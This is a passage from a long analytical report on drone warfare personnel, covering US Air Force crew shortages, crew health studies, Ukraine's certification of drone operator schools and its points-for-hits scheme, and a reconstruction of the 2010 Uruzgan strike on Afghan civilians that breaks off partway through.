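The Air Force plans its squadrons around a crew ratio, the number of crews it needs to keep one drone flying for 24 hours. In 2008 it set the ratio for the Predator at 10 to 1, and later used the same figure for the Reaper.

Ten pilots for one seat is less generous than it may sound. Keeping one pilot at the controls around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just under 17 hours each for ten pilots, who also need time for briefings, paperwork, training, days off and leave. With six pilots, each spends 28 hours a week at the controls and still has all the other duties.

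GAO found that the ratio had usually been between 7 and 8.5 to 1, and officials said it had sometimes fallen to 6 to 1. The target was probably also too low, because the 2008 study behind it left out several squadron jobs, including launching and recovering aircraft and evaluating flight safety. Headquarters officials agreed the ratio should probably go up but said updating it had not been a top priority. The Air Force still had not updated it by March 2016, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2016).

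The Air Force warned in its own instructions that a low crew ratio reduces combat capability and harms flight safety. But it had not set a minimum ratio, so it had no agreed point at which to refuse more work. When it turned down commanders' requests, the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, sometimes overruled it.

In 2015, GAO examined how this was affecting training, using fiscal 2014 records from seven units at Creech. Each pilot was supposed to stay in practice for seven kinds of mission. On average, 35% of the pilots in a unit had completed the training for all seven. This figure covers the training that qualified pilots do to keep up their skills, not their initial course.

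The shortfall varied greatly by mission. At least 91% of the pilots had completed the training for surveillance, a mission they flew every day and could count towards the requirement. For air interdiction, which means destroying or diverting enemy forces before they can be used, an average of 26% had completed the training. Officials at Creech told GAO that less than 2% of their pilots' flying hours went on continuation training.

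GAO warned that the seven units did not represent the whole Air Force. Some of the missing training was also deliberate. In three of the units, a shortage of people had led a commander to tell pilots that they did not need to train for four of the seven missions that year.

In December 2014 the general in charge of Air Combat Command, which runs most of the drone squadrons, wrote that the squadrons had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007. In January 2015 the Secretary of the Air Force said that drone pilots flew six days in a row on average and worked 13- to 14-hour days. In March 2015 the training squadrons at Holloman had only 63% of their planned staff.

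None of this shows that Air Force crews made more mistakes. The closest evidence comes from the Army, whose drones had a higher accident rate than its other aircraft in 2015. Army officials told GAO that poor training had contributed. That year, 61 of 73 Army drone units flew less than half of their minimum training hours.

By 2020 the Air Force had many more crew members, but it was still short. For its 2020 report, GAO compared the posts Congress had funded with the people who filled them in September 2019:

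| Group | Funded posts | People in post | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone pilots | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |
| Pilot instructors at Holloman | 147 | 110 | 25% |
| Sensor-operator instructors at Holloman | 141 | 82 | 42% |

The staffing gap for sensor operators had been under 10% in fiscal 2016. Leaders at one base said that private contractors offered sensor operators two to four times their military pay. The Air Force introduced special pay and bonuses, and the share of sensor operators who re-enlisted after their first term rose from 42% in fiscal 2017 to 64% in the first part of fiscal 2019. But senior sensor operators told GAO that the bonuses were too small to affect their decision, so the money may not explain the whole rise.

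The instructor figures understate the problem because the number of funded posts was out of date. The Air Force had based it on a 2009 course of 49 training days, and the course had since grown to 83. Even with every military post filled, military instructors could have taught only 47% of the longer course. In July 2019 they were teaching 27% of it and contractors 53%, and nobody was teaching the other 20%.

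### How the shortage fed itself

A squadron that is short of pilots can take an experienced instructor from the school and have them flying almost at once. The school then trains fewer new pilots, which leaves the squadron even shorter of pilots the next year. The Air Force did this during its surges, and in fiscal 2011 it cut the capacity of both its training units and its weapons school.

The shortage also affected people who stayed where they were. In the squadrons, pilots who flew combat missions nearly all the time could not practise the missions they rarely flew, and they missed courses that would have helped their careers. Leaders at one base told GAO that crews who wanted a break from combat joined the Air National Guard or left the service. At Holloman, having fewer instructors meant more work for each one, and a training official said this hurt morale and could lead them to leave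 as well.

The school also received less experienced replacements. Under Air Force rules, instructors there should already have been instructors on the aircraft. But of the 25 due to arrive for the session starting in August 2019, 17 had never taught or evaluated crews in a squadron. The school had to train them first, and during that time they filled instructor posts without being able to do the whole job.

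The Air Force suspended about 15% of the syllabus in 2019 so that it could train students with fewer instructors. Students reached their squadrons sooner, but the squadrons presumably had to teach them at least some of what they had missed.

The number of drone pilots rose from about 400 in 2008 to 1,768 in 2019, but the shortage lasted because requirements rose too. Between fiscal 2015 and 2019, the number of pilots the Air Force said it needed grew by about 74%. The school's problems slowed the growth in pilots but do not explain the rise in requirements.

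That also suggests that pausing the growth in patrols could break the cycle. In fiscal 2012 the Air Force held its patrols at 57 to put people back into the training units and restart the weapons school, but the following year it resumed the growth towards 65.

### What the Air Force had fixed by 2026

The Air Force's main promise to crews was its "combat-to-dwell" policy, approved in 2017. Units would spend part of their time on combat missions and part on training, courses and leave. The Air Force planned to have the policy fully in place in fiscal 2024. In 2020, GAO recommended that it track whether recruitment and retention were on course for that date, and work out how many instructors Holloman needed.

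The Air Force updated the number of instructor posts in December 2023. In January 2025 it gave GAO documents showing that it now revises the number every year, using the planned number of students and any changes to the course. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. The revised number does not show how many of the posts are filled.

The Air Force never created the tracking measure, but GAO dropped the recommendation because the shortage had ended. Officials said they could introduce combat-to-dwell because retention was high and requirements had fallen. GAO's staffing figures support their account. The drone-pilot career has had more pilots than funded posts since 2022, and in May 2024 it had 115% of the number needed to fill them. Falling demand helped end a shortage that had persisted through years of bonuses and recruiting plans.

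Crews' time off operations depends on their command. In April 2024, Air Force Special Operations Command adopted a cycle of six months on operations followed by a year off. Air Combat Command planned to start a cycle of six months on and six months off in October 2025. Officials had said that crews needed a year off to attend courses away from their home base, so the Air Combat Command plan would give them too little time even if it ran on schedule.

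In August 2026, GAO still listed both of its 2020 recommendations as closed, and its latest staffing figure was from May 2024. The outlook for pilots is much better than it was in 2020, but there is less evidence about their workload. When GAO followed up on workload, the Air Force provided no figures. It pointed out that drone pilots accepted retention bonuses more often than cockpit pilots, which it treats as a sign of quality of life, though pilots may also accept bonuses for the money.

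In 2015, GAO recommended that the Defense Department say how the services should coordinate their drone training. The department agreed at the time but withdrew its agreement in March 2025, arguing that each service is responsible for its own training and that drones are now too varied for a single strategy. GAO disagrees, and the recommendation remains open.

### Night shifts and going home

Drone crews fly combat missions around the clock from bases where they also live with their families. For its 2020 report, GAO held 14 focus groups with 64 pilots and 41 sensor operators at Cannon, Creech and Shaw Air Force Bases. GAO did not choose the participants to represent all crews, and a count such as "12 of 14 groups" is the number of groups in which a complaint came up, not the share of people who had it.

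Sleep problems were among the most common complaints. Crews changed shifts about every five to eight weeks. Health specialists at Creech said three to four months on one shift is better, because the body clock needs time to adjust. In 2015 the Air Force had set a target of four to six months on each shift, but GAO found that none of the squadrons it visited had met it.

Weekends made this worse. Someone on the midnight-to-8 a.m. shift could keep sleeping by day and hardly see their family, or switch to their family's hours and start the next week exhausted. "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids," one participant said. Another described a survey in their unit in which people on night shifts reported three or four hours of sleep before flying for 8 to 12 hours. This is a second-hand account of an informal survey, so the exact figures are uncertain.

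The main safeguard is a rule that crew members must rest before flying and report any interruption to their rest. Health officials at one base said crews often misreported how much they had slept. Members of one focus group admitted this and explained that if they stopped flying, a colleague would have to take the shift. The rule was therefore least effective in squadrons whose crews most needed rest.

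Crews also complained of health problems including back pain, worsening eyesight and hearing loss, which one person blamed on years of computer fans, air conditioning and headsets. GAO did not test these complaints, but it did check what help was available. At Creech, the psychologist's post had been empty for nine months. At another base, medical staff and a chaplain could not enter the buildings where crews worked because they lacked security clearance, although the Air Force had marked the plan to give them clearance as complete.

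Crews also had to switch between war and home every day, which the Air Force calls being "deployed-on-station". Pilots described this as a problem in all ten focus groups that GAO held for its 2014 report, each with about six to nine pilots. Some said they would rather spend six months overseas, with a clear date for coming home, than three years or more fighting from a base near their house. Those who had done both said they had more administrative work at home. They also could not discuss most of their work with their families, because the missions were secret.

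It is hard to know how much harm this did by itself, because the same people were working long hours on rotating shifts in squadrons that did not have enough pilots. GAO criticised the Air Force for not separating these effects. Comparing fully staffed squadrons with understaffed ones would have helped.

### What the health studies found

The Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed drone crews several times. Its 2011 and 2013 studies, which GAO summarised, found that over 57% of respondents worked more than 50 hours a week. More than half said that shift work caused a moderate to large amount of their stress. *Facets of Occupational Burnout*, the 2011 study by Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, listed the most common causes of stress as long hours, low staffing, changing shifts, remote bases and awkward workstations, none of which involves firing a weapon.

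The researchers told GAO that adding staff would reduce stress the most. Headquarters officials in charge of personnel and operations had not heard of the studies until GAO asked about them. The medical staff had acted on some of the advice, for instance by assigning mental health specialists to three bases, but they could not hire more pilots.

For *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 crew members, of whom 4.3% reported moderate to extreme symptoms that matched the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The article compares this with rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment and less than 1% in drone crews' medical records. A questionnaire cannot diagnose PTSD, and people who volunteer for a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Still,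 the difference between the survey and the medical records suggests that many crew members with symptoms had not seen a doctor about them.

The most direct comparison with cockpit pilots is Otto and Webber's *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (2013), which used medical records. It followed 709 drone pilots and 5,256 cockpit pilots who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, from October 2003 to December 2011. Drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or courses of counselling per 1,000 pilots a year, compared with 15.9 for cockpit pilots.

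That makes the drone pilots' rate 57% higher, but the two groups differed. After adjusting for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems, Otto and Webber estimated that the drone pilots' rate was about 10% higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 10% lower to 50% higher, so the study did not establish a real difference or rule out a fairly large one.

The study's medical records would also miss any pilots who avoided doctors for fear of losing permission to fly. Nearly all of the drone pilots in the study had trained to fly crewed aircraft, because the new career field only began in 2010, so the study provides little evidence about people who have only ever flown drones. It provides none about sensor operators.

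A strike can also cause moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A sensor operator who guided a missile onto a child might feel guilty for years without the nightmares or constant alertness that PTSD questionnaires cover. The low PTSD rates in the surveys are therefore only partly reassuring.

In 13 of GAO's 14 focus groups in 2019, participants said that witnessing or causing violence had harmed them or their colleagues psychologically. According to GAO's summary, *Emotional Reactions to Killing in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers* (Chappelle, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) found that crew members reacted emotionally to what they had done and to their connection with the people they had targeted or protected, despite the distance. GAO cautions that the participants may not have been typical and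 that the results do not apply to all crews. Neither source measured how many people had a moral injury, and strong feelings after a strike do not necessarily amount to one.

Some of the distress may come from poor preparation. In 10 of the 14 groups, people said they or others had not understood at first that the job could involve killing. One said this became clear only on the first day at Holloman, after they had qualified for their wings. In 2010, Air Force researchers had advised telling prospective sensor operators about this before training, although the service was short of them and the researchers expected some to choose another job.

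### The "PlayStation mentality"

Critics of drones have often worried that crews feel too little. In his *Study on Targeted Killings* (2010), Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful executions, warned that people who fight through screens from thousands of miles away risk developing a "PlayStation" mentality to killing. A crew that is in no danger and sees its targets as small figures on a display might come to treat a strike as a game.

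Physical distance from a target does not necessarily create emotional distance, although it is reasonable to worry that it does. A fighter pilot may be a few miles from a target and see it for only moments. As one participant told GAO, "F-16s drop [bombs] and then go." A Reaper crew may watch the same place for hours before a strike and must then keep the camera on it to assess the damage, which can mean looking at body parts.

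Long surveillance brings crews closer to the people they kill than the physical distance would suggest, and lets them see their targets doing ordinary things. The job is unlike most video games, in which enemies have no families and players don't have to count the dead.

The health studies do not fully answer Alston's concern about how readily crews would kill, because they measured how crews felt afterwards. A crew could fire too readily and still regret it later. Crews' enjoyment of the work does not prove him right, either. In 12 of the 14 focus groups, participants said they valued affecting front-line operations every day, which often meant protecting soldiers on the ground.

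Surveys are a poor way to find out whether killing feels like a game to drone crews, because few people would admit that to an Air Force researcher. Recordings of what crews said before strikes, such as the one in Uruzgan in 2010, are more direct evidence.

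## Ukraine's certification of drone operator schools

US Reaper crews train for about a year, while Ukrainian soldiers who fly small drones train for two to six weeks, depending on their specialism, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Научиться летать за несколько дней недостаточно* (June 2026). Ukraine also needs many more operators. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *У 2025 році підготовлено понад 5 тис. операторів БпАК*, the Defence Ministry counted over 5,000 newly trained operators in 2025. That is nearly three times the number of drone pilots in the US Air Force in 2019.

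Many of them fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that send live video from an onboard camera to the operator's goggles or screen. Some carry supplies, and others carry explosives and blow up when they reach a target.

Dozens of private training centres had been operating since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 without systematic state regulation, as Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, acknowledged in Ukrainska Pravda's *Government starts certification of private schools for drone operators* (2024). The government began a two-year certification trial in October 2024 and introduced new rules in December 2026.

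### Who runs the schools

The armed forces have their own training centres, and some fighting units also run courses. At the 3rd Army Corps' Killhouse academy, students steer small drones through hoops and hanging tyres in a warehouse. The basic course costs about $180 for Ukrainians and twice that for foreigners, according to Crimes.bg's *Пилотите на военни дронове в Украйна минават през смъртоносния тест "Killhouse"*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Soldiers get a discount, and members of the corps pay nothing. Most students are soldiers, but civilians also attend. Some students are only 15 and need their parents' permission.

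Victory Drones, a volunteer project founded by the war veteran Maria Berlinska, also offers soldiers a free three-week technical course with the manufacturer F-Drones. It covers electronics, radio links, software, fault-finding and repair, and includes a lot of field practice. Applicants must first complete an online course and an entrance test, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Victory Drones and F-Drones launch engineering course for military*.

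The Global Drone Academy in Kyiv, which trains soldiers and civilians, was the first private school to win approval under the trial. The ministry approved it through a simplified procedure two weeks after the trial began (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *The Ministry of Defence certified the first private school for drone operators*).

### How the trial worked

According to UNN's *Cabinet of Ministers launches pilot project to certify UAV operator schools*, the trial's official purpose was to increase Ukraine's capacity to train drone pilots, instructors and crew members. Denys Shmyhal, the prime minister at the time, also promised clear requirements and more uniform training. These aims partly conflict, because stricter requirements would leave fewer schools able to teach.

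To open, a school needed at least three drones, more than three certified instructors and a training programme for the drones it used. Each school wrote its own programme to meet the ministry's requirements, according to *More than 10 private UAV schools completed certification in October* (2024). A commission approved or rejected each application within five days.

The practical examination was probably a better safeguard than this quick review. Schools brought in representatives of military training centres for it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Defence has certified over 30 schools for drone operators*. Graduates who passed received a certificate and a recommendation for a military specialty, the official qualification for a particular job in the forces. Civilians had to join up and complete basic military training before receiving the specialty itself.

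In December 2025 the ministry also allowed the schools to train ground robot operators, as reported in ArmyInform's *UAV pilot schools granted the right to train ground robotic systems specialists* (2025). According to *Школи з підготовки пілотів БпЛА зможуть готувати та сертифікувати операторів НРК*, a military unit could give a civilian a voucher for this training, and the civilian could then enlist in that specialty. The armed forces were to check teaching quality.

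The ministry also delegated some of its powers to the schools' own association, the Independent Association of UAV Schools of Ukraine. The order *Про надання статусу саморегулівної організації та делегування повноважень* let the association train and certify instructors, write their examinations, and approve the training requirements for drone pilots and crews. People who teach every day are likely to notice quickly when a course is out of date, but an association of schools also has an interest in requirements that its members can meet cheaply. In another order, *Про організацію виконання у Міністерстві оборони України постанови Кабінету Міністрів України* (2025), the ministry kept the power to check the association's work.

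The number of schools that took part is unclear. After the trial began, the ministry announced that it had certified 33 organisations. Its summary of 2025 gives only 8 certified organisations, but 34 with permission to train, 19 of which taught people to fly aerial drones. The ministry may have changed what it counted as certified.

### What operators have to learn

During the trial, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence set four qualification levels in its *Вимоги щодо підготовки, перепідготовки, підвищення кваліфікації зовнішніх пілотів та членів екіпажів*. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

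| Level | Type of drone | Height limit | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Micro and mini | 900 m | Weather, maps, airspace rules, flight planning, communications, aerodynamics, take-off and landing, emergencies, loss of the link |
| II | Small | 1,500 m | Radio navigation, flight plans, wind and fuel calculations, position reports |
| III | Tactical | 5,500 m | Basic flying by instruments, using other airfields, checking traffic-avoidance equipment |
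| IV | Operational and strategic | None given | Full instrument flight, satellite communications |

The list resembles a syllabus for conventional pilots. Even at level I, it includes descending on a glide path, abandoning a landing and filling in the paperwork afterwards. That suits operators of reconnaissance drones, which return and land, but much of it is irrelevant to those who fly FPV drones into targets.

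A rule at the end of the document requires level IV for any flight beyond line of sight ("BLOS"), whatever the size of the drone. The document leaves the definition of BLOS to a separate set of flight rules. It probably means beyond the reach of a direct radio link, since level IV is the first to include satellite communications. If it meant out of the operator's own sight, nearly every FPV operator would need to learn instrument approaches and satellite communications, which would be hard to fit into a course of a few weeks.

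### A few weeks, and many hours on a simulator

Students learn to keep a drone in the air in a few days. According to RBC-Ukraine, they spend the rest of the course learning to deal with weather, terrain, jamming and the enemy at the same time. Reconnaissance crews have an especially difficult job because they must also find targets and help the artillery correct its fire. Bad weather can lengthen the course if students cannot get enough practice outdoors.

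Mykola Smetaniuk, a training consultant at Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity that supports the military, told RBC-Ukraine that a training centre must not release students who fall below the minimum level for combat. He also said that commanders want well-trained people but are not always willing to spare them for more than a month. A longer course might therefore produce better operators, but commanders might send fewer soldiers to it. The US Air Force had a similar problem when squadrons needed crews immediately but its school needed time to train them.

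Simulators let students crash repeatedly without destroying a drone. ČT24's *Od stíhačů po kulomety. Takto ukrajinské jednotky cvičí sestřelování ruských dronů* carries a report by the Ukrainian station Suspilne Donbas on Oberih, a border guard air-defence unit that trains operators of interceptor drones, which attack other drones in flight. The head of the unit's interceptor section said his own instructors had told him it takes a hundred hours on a simulator to become good enough to fly a real FPV drone. At eight hours a day, that would take more than twelve days, most of a two-week course.

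Students can do some of these hours beforehand. *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the free simulator UFDS has added two Ukrainian interceptor drones, so operators can practise with each model before they receive it.

Age seems to be a poor guide to who will do well. An Oberih officer said a 20-year-old might lack the necessary hand-eye coordination, while a 59-year-old former crane operator might learn in a week or two. This is only one officer's impression, but it is a reason to test applicants on a simulator before admitting them.

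### The rules of December 2026

The government adopted the new rules in early December 2026 and announced them in Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Уряд ухвалив нові правила для шкіл, які готують операторів дронів*. Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi's statement, carried by Interfax-Ukraine, sets out the main changes:

- The rules cover the certification of schools and the certificates of pilots, operators, instructors and crew members.
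- The Defence Ministry monitors the quality of training, and schools report to it every quarter.
- Schools certified during the trial can continue teaching, but must go through certification again once the ministry has approved minimum requirements.
- Certificates that people already hold remain valid.

The minimum requirements will determine how strict the system is. Koretskyi gave no date for them in the statement, so for now schools can keep teaching under their trial certificates. He also did not say whether the schools' association would keep its role in setting requirements.

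How useful the quarterly reports are will depend on what schools must include. TSN's *Кабмін змінив правила підготовки операторів дронів* describes them as reports on the results of training. If that means the number of graduates, a school could improve its figures by making the course easier. Reports from the units that receive the graduates would be harder to manipulate.

UA.News' *Кабмін змінив правила для шкіл операторів дронів* quotes Koretskyi as promising operators that they would not have to retake anything. This is understandable, because retesting thousands of people would take many of them away from the front, but an operator certified in 2024 may have learned on equipment that is now out of date. BlueBird Tech Academy told RBC-Ukraine that operators must keep practising after the course because the technology and the way people use it change quickly. Operators with old certificates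 will have to get that practice in their units.

### Whether the training works

The ministry's totals count schools and graduates but do not compare the graduates' losses or successes with those of soldiers who learned elsewhere, so they do not show whether certification produces better operators. Koretskyi said the government had based the new rules on the trial's results, but his statement did not include those results. The 2025 order required the ministry to report them to the Cabinet within two months of the trial's end.

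The Oberih course gives no marks. The officer told Suspilne Donbas that the only measure is whether the operator damages a target in combat. This is closer to what the army cares about than an examination score, but it is a noisy measure of teaching because an operator's results also depend on the weather, jamming, the supply of drones and the part of the front where the unit is fighting.

RBC-Ukraine reports that there is still some distrust of training centres in the army, although more instructors now serve periods in combat units and update their courses afterwards. That distrust could reflect bad teaching or just old habits. The ministry planned to keep a register of certified schools and their graduates, which would allow a better test of teaching quality by comparing graduates of different schools who serve in similar units on the same part of the front.

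### When software flies the last stretch

On some Ukrainian attack drones, software now steers the last part of the flight. The operator selects a target on the screen, and the software tracks it in the camera image, so the drone can continue even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that automated guidance could raise the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The army wants the technology for this potential gain, although the estimate is rough.

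Software can track a vehicle accurately without identifying who is inside. The operator still has to decide whether the target is military, whether nearby civilians make the attack unlawful, and whether the software has locked on to the right object.

Automation can force the operator to make these decisions earlier. Someone steering by hand sees the target more clearly as the drone approaches, and can turn away at the last moment if the person who looked like a soldier turns out to be a farmer. With automated guidance, the operator may commit to the attack from further away, when the picture shows less detail. The operator can still cancel while the link works and the system allows it, but once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a child walks into view.

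The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Ukraine, requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. It also forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An operator who might lose the ability to cancel an attack therefore has to be more certain before handing control to the software. Courses could reasonably spend less time on precise steering and more on recognising targets and deciding when not to attack.

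### The law of war in the syllabus

The ministry's trial requirements do not list the law of war as a subject. They include understanding the combat task and managing the crew, but not deciding whether a target is lawful.

Operators may still learn it. The same Protocol obliges states to include its rules in military instruction, so soldiers may study them in basic training. Civilian graduates must also complete basic training before receiving their specialty. Schools can also add the subject to their own programmes.

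Basic training is a weak substitute for practice in the job. A drone operator may have to recognise that a soldier on camera is trying to surrender, or tell an ambulance from a supply truck in a poor image. Simulators would be a good place to practise this, and some exercises could require the operator to hold fire. The ministry could make simulator practice compulsory when it writes the new minimum standards. Mistakes can be fatal, and deliberate attacks on civilians are crimes. Prosecutors have pursued drone operators for such attacks in Kherson.

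### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also rewards combat results directly. Under a government scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or e-Points, units upload video of their strikes, and reviewers award points for the hits they confirm from the footage. Units can spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, a state-backed online marketplace.

The government changes the point values as its priorities change. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that the government had doubled the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12, while using a drone to help capture one earned 120. Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers, which helps explain the difference.

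Fedorov, who championed the scheme, argued that it sends equipment to the units that use it best and motivates soldiers. The government also learns from the videos which drones work. His argument is a serious one because equipment is short and a central office may not know what each unit needs. Units can also choose their own equipment instead of waiting for whatever the army sends.

Some soldiers criticised the points scheme when they spoke to the BBC in July 2025. One complained that units wasted drones on already disabled vehicles to collect points. Another objected to turning death into a source of profit, and doubted that points would help exhausted soldiers who were deserting. The scheme could also widen the gap between units, because those with the best equipment score the most points and can then buy more.

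The worry about a "PlayStation mentality" is stronger here than it was for Reaper crews because this scheme awards points. A soldier may still take killing seriously when it earns the unit points, and the reward is equipment that could keep the unit alive. But the points could affect a doubtful decision, such as whether to attack someone who might be trying to surrender. The high value of a capture gives soldiers a reason to take prisoners instead, at least when that is possible.

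Reviewers could reduce this risk by checking whether a strike looks lawful as well as whether it hit. If the footage looked suspicious, they could refuse to award points and refer it to investigators. But they would see only what the unit uploaded, and a unit that had done something wrong would be unlikely to upload the video.

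## The Uruzgan air strike of February 2010

On the morning of 21 February 2010, US Army helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. An Army captain had mistaken the vehicles for a Taliban convoy trying to surround his men. A Predator crew in Nevada and a team of screeners in Florida had been watching the vehicles for about three and a half hours.

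Major General Timothy McHale led the military's investigation. The Defense Department released his file in 28 parts, which ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011) catalogues. Censors removed much of the file, and 83 consecutive pages are missing from a part supplied by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for Afghanistan. The geographer Derek Gregory worked through the file for Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and its sequel, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which together give the most detailed account of the hours before the strike. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the crew's conversations and radio calls, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under freedom of information law.

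Accounts of the death toll differ. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that up to 23 people were killed and 12 injured. An Associated Press story in the Lawrence Journal-World, *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, adds that the wounded included a woman and three children. The Los Angeles Times (2011) put the dead at 15 or more. According to the anti-war campaigner David Swanson, survivors counted 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. He also says the military paid about $4,000 to the family of each victim it acknowledged.

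### Who could see the video, and who could not

Before dawn, helicopters had flown the captain's 12-member Special Forces team to the village of Khod with 50 Afghan police and soldiers. They had come to find a suspected bomb factory but were under orders not to start searching until 6:15. They waited in the dark for three hours, listening to intercepted radio messages in which Taliban fighters called for reinforcements and talked of surrounding them. On an earlier mission, an ambush had wounded five of the captain's soldiers as they left their helicopters.

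At 4:54 the crew of an AC-130, a large crewed gunship, found the vehicles five or six kilometres from Khod. The captain's air controller, an Air Force sergeant who spoke to the aircraft for him, immediately replied that the vehicles were "bad". The Predator did not have them on camera until 5:09, so they were under suspicion before the drone crew saw them.

Neither the captain nor the controller could see the Predator's video. They had left their portable receiver behind, partly because they expected analysts with large screens to interpret the video better. They could not read the military chat room either. The Predator crew didn't know this, and the controller depended on the pilot's descriptions far more than the pilot realised.

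The screeners worked at Hurlburt Field in Florida. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from Andrew Cockburn's book, describes one analyst watching the video while another typed conclusions for the screeners, who sent them by chat to the Predator's mission coordinator. The coordinator read them out to the pilot, the pilot radioed the controller, and the controller told the captain. A sighting could pass through six people before it reached the captain. The screeners could also type to the Special Forces headquarters at Kandahar, but they could not contact the ground team.

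### What the crew saw, and what they passed on

The messages changed on the way. All times are local.

| Time | On the video | Screeners' messages | Talk among the crew | Radioed to the controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5:13 | People near the vehicles, holding objects | None recorded | "Possible mortars" | People "moving tactically", with objects the crew cannot identify |
| 5:34 | A man in the back of the pickup | A possible weapon | The pilot and sensor operator think they see a rifle | A possible weapon, then a "possible rifle" |
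| 5:36–5:38 | People loading an SUV | One child, then two | The sensor operator and coordinator doubt that there are any children | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | People getting back into the vehicles | A man helps a child into the SUV | Two men are wrestling; somebody has been thrown into the pickup | "Potential use of human shields" |
| About 6:15 | The passengers get out, and some pray | An adolescent; another weapon | Praying is what the Taliban do; "teenagers can fight" | 18 passengers, spreading out |
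| 7:08–7:22 | The vehicles drive west along a ridge | They are leaving the area, and are too far away to be flanking | They may be flanking; it is too soon to tell | Too early to say; later, the road is turning south |
| After 7:30 | The vehicles stop for repairs | Two possible children, then one adolescent | About 12 years old | 21 men, no women, two possible children; then "early teens"; then one adolescent |

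The "18 passengers" call comes from The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, which reprints the opening of the Los Angeles Times reconstruction.

The crew treated reports of children and reports of weapons differently. At 5:38 the screeners typed that two children were at the SUV, and the pilot passed this on as two "possible" children. He later told McHale that the crew added the word when they were unsure of a screener's call. This habit would have been sensible if he had been equally cautious about reports of weapons, but a few minutes earlier he had changed the screeners' "possible weapon" to the more specific "possible rifle". He also complained to his crew that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles.

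An intelligence sergeant at Bagram Air Field read the chat messages into McHale's record, but it is unclear whether he read them word for word. He said afterwards that everything had been described as "possible" before the strike, but the messages he read out about children did not contain that word.

Two hours later, the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew answered without checking with the screeners, who then agreed and reduced their count of children to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although no one had reported an armed child in the recorded calls.

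The reports of weapons became more definite the further they got from the people watching the video. At 5:13 the pilot said that he could not identify the objects. Soon afterwards the controller described them as "cylindrical". At 5:36 the headquarters at Kandahar logged a report from the captain that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". By about 6:30 the commander of the helicopters was on his way to what he described as two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

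Nobody had seen a heavy weapon on the vehicles. The only earlier log entry about heavy weapons concerned Taliban fighters coming from the south, and was made before the gunship found the vehicles in the north. McHale counted three positive identifications of a weapon in the whole period, some of which may have been of the same one. Rifles are common in rural Afghanistan, so even three among that many men would be weak evidence of an attack.

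The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. At 5:45 the controller said that the captain had declared an "AirTIC", an unofficial Special Forces term for getting aircraft overhead before any fighting starts. The duty officers who passed the request along shortened the term to "TIC" (troops in contact), which means that soldiers are exchanging fire with the enemy. One of the helicopter pilots said he believed the team was "about to get rolled".

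### The turn to the west

Shortly before 7:00, two F-15 jets flew over. This infuriated the captain, who had wanted quiet, low-flying helicopters. The vehicles turned and drove west along a ridge, away from Khod.

The controller thought they were either avoiding a fight or flanking, which means circling round to attack from the side. The lead screener, who had been plotting their route on a digital map, concluded that they were leaving. She typed this to the mission coordinator, who replied that it was too soon to tell. She sent a second, more urgent message saying they were too far from the US troops to be flanking. The coordinator thought the jets had "spooked" them.

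Her assessment never reached the controller. The coordinator suggested to the pilot that the vehicles might have given up, but did not say that this was the screeners' view, and the crew went back to looking for roads that led south. At 8:06 the controller asked to be told "as soon as" the vehicles turned towards Khod, and the pilot promised to tell him.

The captain had other reasons to worry by then. His outposts reported women and children leaving their villages, which he took as a sign that an attack was coming. The controller also told the pilot about "special intelligence" that the group was trying to join other fighters. The surviving documents do not show where this intelligence came from.

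### Kandahar's plan to stop the vehicles

The headquarters at Kandahar had the video on a large screen, but for most of the night the officer in charge only watched it. He had been in the post for three weeks, and his commander described him as "barely adequate". The three officers senior to him were asleep, and he decided not to wake them.

The day shift took over at 7:35 and fetched a military lawyer, Brad Cowan. He saw no hostile act or sign of hostile intent. The vehicles were moving away and had no visible heavy weapons. He reasoned that if the screeners could make out a child on such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. Cowan recommended a show of force instead of an attack.

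Colonel Gus Benton, the next commander up, was at Bagram and wanted a strike. He telephoned Kandahar at 8:20, convinced that the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. According to McHale's team, they were moving away from the village. They were about 5.5 km from it when the gunship crew first saw them and 15 km away when the helicopters hit them. Benton admitted that he had missed an icon on the video that showed which way they were heading.

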